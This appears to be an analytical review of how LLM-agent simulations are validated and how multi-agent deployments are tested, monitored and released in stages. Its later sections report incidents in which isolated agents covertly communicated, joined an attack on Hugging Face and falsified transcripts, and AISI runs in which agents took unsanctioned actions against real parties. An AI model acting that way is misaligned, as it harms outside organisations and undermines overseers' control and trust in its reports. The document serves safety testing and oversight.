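Drawing a different set of personas also made no significant difference across all eight models. This is reassuring about the risk of unlucky samples of agents, but it may be because, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, the models do not capture how differences between people affect outcomes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* likewise reports criticism that language-model agents drift towards an "average persona", in which case exchanging one agent for another would change little.

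*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models, four ways of building personas and two ways of prompting against 15 studies of how people handle online security and privacy. Every model averaged between 50 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. The effect of a persona method sometimes depended on the model, but prompts based on theories of how people weigh privacy against convenience raised the scores under all four persona methods.

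Some configurations scored above 95 on single tests of behaviour, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Let *r* be how many times as common a behaviour is in one condition as in the other. By the formula that Li and colleagues give for these tests, a simulation in which the condition makes no difference (*r* = 1) scores 50. Above that, the score is

50 + 50 × ln *r* / ln 100,

up to a maximum of 100. A score of 95 therefore requires the behaviour to be about 63 times as common in one condition as in the other. The formula rewards a large effect in the right direction without comparing its size with the effect in people, so an exaggerated simulation can score higher than an accurate one.

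### An audit that grows with the claim

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends varying prompts, personas, initial conditions and model parameters, and cites evidence that researchers rarely do this. Ye and colleagues turn similar advice into a formal audit. Their checklist, TRAILS, lists five kinds of change to representation and eight to design, and researchers apply it in five steps.

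1. State the claim and what would count as preserving it, such as the direction of an effect or its size within a given tolerance.
2. Place each possible change on the checklist, and decide whether it is relevant to the phenomenon. A relevant change has a counterpart in human life or social theory.
3. Choose the changes to test, the number of runs and the criterion for success before seeing the results.
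4. Report the size and uncertainty of every effect.
5. Give a verdict. The claim is robust if it survives all the changes tested, and limited in scope if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions. It is implementation-sensitive if an irrelevant change overturns it. If the evidence is too thin, the verdict is inconclusive.

The audit classified the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably as "implementation-sensitive" because the finding depended on the format of the persona, which should not matter. The result for the claim that the social network produces echo chambers was inconclusive because the team had not specified how much clustering counts as an echo chamber.

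*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the breadth of an audit should depend on how the result will be used. Researchers who use a simulation to suggest hypotheses need only show that the result does not come from a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens requires varying the agents, their memory, their interactions, the environment and the measurements. Policy advice requires the broadest audit. The ranking is sensible because a false policy prediction may harm people, while a false hypothesis may waste a study. However, the ranking does not specify how many changes would be enough for any of these uses.

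The second step leaves much to judgement. Ye and colleagues class feed size and the probability that an agent is active as irrelevant to the echo chamber, although real platforms differ in both. If a researcher reclassified activity as relevant, its effect would narrow the claim instead of counting against it. Classifying parameters in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting the classification to fit the results, but does not make it correct.

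TRAILS also leaves measurement and evaluation to a separate stage, so a simulation could pass an audit even if its scoring rule rewards exaggeration, as the rule in the privacy experiments does. The audit does not require testing changes in combination, either. Three options for each of its 13 kinds of change give about 1.6 million combinations, but 27 configurations are enough to include every pair of options from different kinds. Running each configuration 30 times would add 810 runs to the audit, which is feasible for a simulation as small as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

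The researcher chooses the options and may not think of the harmful one. If Ye and colleagues had compared only prose with a table, they would have found a difference of 1.2 points between two GPT-5.2 agents and might have called cooperation robust to persona format. Drawing some rewrites at random would reduce this risk. A new version of the language model still requires a new audit, because its behaviour is not tied closely enough to the old version's for the earlier verdict to apply.

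### Whether the agents behave like people

A result that holds under every change of wording may still be wrong about people. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers had checked 35 simulations with interacting language-model agents, which they found in a search in March 2025. They sorted the checks into five kinds: judgements of plausibility by people or language models, comparison with well-known social patterns, comparison with similar models, comparison with human data, and tests of internal consistency such as sensitivity analysis.

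Many of the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review relied on plausibility, or on measures only loosely connected with the process they meant to explain. In one, people tried to tell simulated Reddit conversations from real ones. That is a fair test of whether the text is convincing, but a simulation could pass it and still model the spread of opinions incorrectly. Larooij and Törnberg ask that checks match the model's purpose, use data from people, and cover several runs and, where possible, several settings. A single reader classified the studies, so some classifications may be debatable. The review also predates the 2026 comparisons with human experiments.

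The review also gives reasons why language models may make validation harder. Researchers cannot trace a model's reply to a rule, as they can a Schelling agent's move. The models often reproduce stereotypes when they play members of a group. And because their training data include scientific literature, an apparent discovery may be a known result that the model learned in training. For example, a simulated town might segregate because the language model has learned about segregation models, rather than because of how the agents interact. Larooij and Törnberg regard these as problems to solve, not as proof that validation is impossible.

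Zheng and colleagues found that such knowledge does not guarantee a correct simulation. When they asked GLM-5.3 to predict the direction of each experimental effect, it scored 0.847, compared with 0.453 when its agents acted out the experiments. All eight models scored higher when predicting than when simulating. Giving GLM-5.3 its own predictions before the simulation raised the simulation score only to 0.520, an improvement that could be due to chance.

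The simulations also did worse as the number of steps between the experimental change and the outcome increased. Across the eight models, the average score was 0.533 for experiments on markets, reputation and labour, but 0.011 for those on networks and communication. In the latter group, simulated effects were in the wrong direction almost as often as the right one. When asked directly about the same network experiments, the models scored 0.596. There were only seven network experiments, but they involve the kind of group behaviour that researchers build agent-based models to explain.

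## From simulated agents to deployed ones

When language-model agents are the product, it matters less whether they behave like people. A company that plans to use them for purchasing or customer service can test the same agents, with the same prompts and tools, in a simulated environment before they handle real orders or customers. Only the environment is then a model, and the company needs to know how far finding no failures in it supports a claim about the deployed system.

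### Why single prompts are not enough

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue for simulation in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations that control all the agents they deploy. An agent's next action depends on its history, including earlier messages from other agents and changes in the environment, so it may behave quite differently after several rounds than at the start. Sending single prompts to single agents never produces these histories, and there are too many to write out by hand. If an agent can receive any of ten messages in each of ten rounds, it has ten billion possible histories. A simulation also samples only a few of these histories, but the agents produce them by interacting, as they would in use.

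In one example, a forecasting agent misreads a sales figure, and the agents responsible for purchasing, production and shipping act on the mistake. The purchasing agent would pass a test that gave it a correct forecast.

Reid and colleagues suggest running such a simulation for a long time, rewording prompts without changing their meaning, breaking a tool or a communication channel, and adding a malfunctioning agent. They also suggest raising the number of agents and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour.

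A simple model shows how such a change can arise. Suppose that an agent with a false belief passes it to each other agent with a probability of 1 per cent. In a group of 50, each affected agent passes the error directly to about half an agent on average. Most chains soon end, and a typical error reaches about two agents in all. In a group of 200 of the same agents, each affected agent initially passes the error to about two others on average, and a single error has roughly an 80 per cent chance of reaching some 160 agents. The change begins at about 100 agents, above which each error initially causes more than one new error on average.

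A million runs with 50 agents would give a very precise estimate for 50 agents but would not show what happens with 200. A few dozen runs at each of several group sizes would reveal the change. But the threshold also depends on the other settings. If a longer memory doubled the chance of passing on an error, the threshold would fall to about 50 agents, and a tester who had varied only the group size would have misestimated it.

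Reid and colleagues also note that simulations can mislead when testers give agents fewer tools than they will have in use, feed them tidier information, or stop the runs before slow effects appear. Adding detail does not necessarily help, because a detailed simulation may resemble realistic systems in general and still be hard to match to a particular deployment.

### What ten thousand clean runs allow

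If 10,000 independent runs produce no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A system used a million times a day could still fail about 300 times a day within that limit. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million runs without a failure.

The limit on the failure rate applies to deployment only if the tests resemble real use. If 1 per cent of a million daily uses are of a kind the tests never included, and a tenth of those fail, the system fails 1,000 times a day even though it passed every test. Running the same tests more times would lower the calculated limit without preventing any of these failures.

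To allow for such differences, Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, which is larger the less one trusts the simulation. If the simulation produced no failures, a tester can multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead, because zero times any factor is still zero. With a factor of ten, 10,000 runs without a failure support a limit of 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures a day. The factor itself is a judgement, and a tester can't find out whether ten is enough by running more simulations.

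Failures can also cluster in time even when their average rate is limited. An average of 137 failures a day could mean 137 every day, or a million on one day every 20 years. Groups of similar agents are prone to such clusters. Reid and colleagues call it monoculture collapse when agents that share a model make the same mistake at once, as when five fraud-detection agents all miss a new kind of fraud. A test using cases from ordinary days would probably contain no such event.

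### When one failure in a billion is too many

Engineers faced the same problem when software began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli described it at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Life-critical systems typically had to keep the probability of failure to about one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of about ten billion hours, or over a million years, before it first fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

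They also considered whether the gains from fixing bugs could replace some of this testing. In six experimental programs, the failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed bugs, and a statistical model could extrapolate the trend to lower rates. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that they take extremely long to find. By this model, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

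Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

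The argument is weaker for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. Many language-model agents make few decisions a day, and a tester can run many copies of them at once. At ten cents a run, the three million clean runs needed to support a failure rate of one in a million would cost $300,000, and supporting a rate of one in a billion would cost $300 million. Somebody would also have to judge whether each run had gone well.

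In another respect, agents are harder to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant. They point out that if it varies with time, testers must also put the system into the state it would have reached at each time they want to test. For agents that accumulate messages and memories, the chance of failure almost certainly varies with time.

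Adding agents to check one another's work may not solve the problem either. If three agents each independently miss an error once in 1,000 cases, all three miss it once in a billion. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot assume this independence, even when separate teams write the programs, because testing it at these rates is as impractical as testing the whole system. If a shared flaw defeats all three agents in one case out of 10,000, the true failure rate is 100,000 times the calculated one.

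### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A tester can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look harmless if the model answers it once. Repeated answers can reveal the risk, and when the behaviour is a particular piece of text, researchers can calculate its probability directly from the model. The paper uses these probabilities to forecast rare failures in four steps.

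1. Draw a sample of queries from those expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of the *n* queries.

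The third step relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a broad family of distributions, ψ is nearly linear in ln *S* far enough into the tail, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Two measured points are enough to illustrate the calculation.

| Share of queries at or above this level | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | measured |
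| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0022 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |

With these numbers, each tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln *p* by a third. An ordinary test that ran 1,000 such queries once each would very probably miss the behaviour, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce it about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the share was 72 per cent and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts outside the factor of ten must therefore have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors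 concerned very small probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This is an advantage for safety, since a low forecast gives false reassurance.

They also tested how models with different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For individual questions, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the smaller sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Models may also act differently with real tools than their answers to such questions suggest.

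The rule of three requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but a tester can't use it to distinguish a failure slightly too rare to appear in the test from one that never happens. Jones and colleagues' forecasts provide more information, but they depend on the assumptions that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the observed data and that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. The second assumption can fail because people who want a model to misbehave will change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues did not test either kind of change.

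Applying the method to a group of agents would raise further difficulties. The equivalent of a query is a whole starting situation, and measuring its elicitation probability means running the group from that situation hundreds or thousands of times. A failure that arises only above a threshold, like the spreading error in a group of 200, might also have no measurable tail below it. If every situation tested with 50 agents has a probability of practically zero, there is no trend to extrapolate to larger groups.

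### A market of buying and selling agents

The guide by Reid and colleagues leaves out settings in which agents belong to different owners. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, presents an open-source simulation of such a setting, where some agents act for consumers and others for businesses. The agents search for one another, make inquiries, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions, so researchers can follow a purchase from beginning to end. They can measure how much participants gain and whether the agents are biased or easy to manipulate.

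The experiments compare markets that use current agents to ideal behaviour and to markets without agents. Other researchers can substitute their own agents, change the market's design or add other goods and services. The environment includes the sequence from search to transaction, and its consumers and businesses come from synthetic data. The absolute gains depend on how that data was generated, so comparisons between two kinds of agent in the same market are more trustworthy. Because the set of businesses is fixed, the experiments also can't show what would happen once sellers learned how buying agents choose and adapted their offers.

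The mix of agents is itself a large parameter space. If five language models compete on each side of the market, and each model's share varies in steps of 20 per cent, there are 126 possible mixes on each side and 15,876 for the whole market. Varying the prompts, the number of agents or the rules multiplies the total further. Experiments in which all the buyers use the same model can cover only five of the 126 mixes on their side. The owner of one agent can't choose the mix it will meet in a real market, and that mix changes whenever somebody else switches to a different model.

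If the agents in a simulated market can reach one another only through the market's search and messaging, the simulation also excludes any failure that requires another channel. Real agents may find such a channel, as they did in July 2026.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

That month OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on separate cybersecurity tasks and intended them to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

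As a group, the agents did things that single agents of similar ability probably could not have done, partly because some risked their own tasks by running experiments to inform the others. Contact also affected what individual agents did, and over 90 per cent of those active on the shared channel during the attack soon joined the attack. Testing the agents separately would have revealed neither effect.

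A simulation based on this evaluation's design would have had no links between agents, although 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs. As with aging on the checkerboard, exploring the other settings could not have found a failure that depended on such links.

Other settings mattered as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another. The evaluation also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In later tests, adding the public product's standard instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A failure rate measured with those safeguards would therefore have been a very poor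 guide to the rate without them, and vice versa.

The incident is good evidence that an assumption about which agents can interact may be false in practice. It can't show whether a wider sample of configurations would have given warning, because nobody had sampled the possible configurations and declared the rest safe. The evidence also has gaps, because the outside investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week of activity, and agreed that the company could remove non-public information from their report.

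### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models 122 times in all on simulated computer networks, each time with a security puzzle to solve. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the task that affected or targeted real people and organisations. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it.

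| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are less informative than they look. By the rule of three, 44 clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to about 7 per cent for the other five models taken together. The runs also were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The formulas for clean and failed runs all require that one run can't influence another, which can't be assumed when agents have an open internet connection.

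The results also cannot show which setting was responsible, because internet access was on and the filters were off in every run. AISI also found that some task instructions were faulty and led agents to treat the puzzle as unsolvable within the rules, though agents sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions. Separating the effects of access, filters and instructions would take eight configurations, run on a sealed imitation of the internet. AISI was measuring ability, not exploring settings, and it warns that the figures do not indicate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. They do show that it can appear under a combination of settings that testers routinely use but the public versions of the models never have.

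### Releasing in stages

If tests can't cover everything, an organisation can limit the damage from what the tests missed. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to a realistic but isolated test, then to a small pilot with extra human oversight, and only then to full use.

By the rule of three, if the next stage after *n* clean uses has ten times as many uses, its expected number of failures could still be as high as 3/*n* × 10*n* = 30, compared with 6 if it has only twice as many. Smaller steps therefore mean fewer failures before somebody can react, but they slow the release. Growing from 10,000 uses to a million takes seven doublings but only two tenfold steps. The uses in a pilot are also real, so there is much less doubt about whether the tests resemble deployment.

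This helps protect an organisation against failures it can survive a few times, but not against a catastrophic first failure. It also works less well for interacting agents than for separate ones, because a larger release may change the system as well as the number of uses. With the spreading error described earlier, no number of clean weeks with 50 agents would show how 200 will behave. An organisation should therefore restart its count of clean uses when it increases the number of interacting agents. Reid and colleagues add that close human oversight during a pilot can hide coordination failures that emerge once the humans step back.

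### Limiting numbers and connections

Keeping groups small can hold the spread of errors below the threshold. If each of the 200 agents could contact only 50 others, each error would again cause about half a new error on average, and most chains would die out. Splitting the agents into four separate groups of 50 would have the same effect. Nobody has to know which messages are dangerous for such limits to work, so they also help against failures that nobody has thought of. But they remove some of the benefit of having many agents, and an organisation that does not know where the threshold lies may set the limit too high.

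The limit on connections must also hold in practice. At OpenAI, agents that were meant to have no connections communicated through shared infrastructure that served another purpose. AISI has concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries, and is tightening its control of internet access. The lesson for testers is to treat isolation as one more setting and to run some simulations in which it has failed.

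### Monitoring and acting on the results

Monitoring can catch a failure that no test included, provided the monitor watches for something the failure changes. OpenAI had automatic monitors that read its models' reasoning text, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company later found that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but it overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. They could perform much worse on the next unfamiliar failure. The records that monitors rely on may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated.

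Somebody must also act on the warning. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn of its significance (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of its alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI is now adding monitors that check an evaluation while it runs.

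False alarms make quick action harder. In a system with a million uses and 300 failures a day, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of sound uses would catch 285 failures and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If only three uses a day failed, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms, and staff might soon stop taking them seriously. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability as it rises during deployment, which could give warning before the first failure, but only for behaviour that becomes gradually more likely.

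### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Reid and colleagues advise that an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool is effectively a different agent, and a new language model is a larger change than either. If a system has passed 10,000 runs with the old model and 1,000 with the new one, the upper limit on the new system's failure rate is 0.3 per cent, not the 0.027 per cent calculated from all the runs combined. The tester can still start with configurations that failed before, but should then draw new random ones as well, because an update can remove an old failure and create another somewhere else.

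Judgements about the test conditions also need to be reviewed as systems change. AISI considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models became more capable. If a language model scores the results, Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking that model against human judges whenever it or the system changes.

An organisation can schedule all this for agents it controls, but not in a shared market, where other parties' agents may change at any time without notice. There it can retest its own agents against varied partners and limit what they may do without approval, but it will have to learn about most changes in other agents by monitoring.
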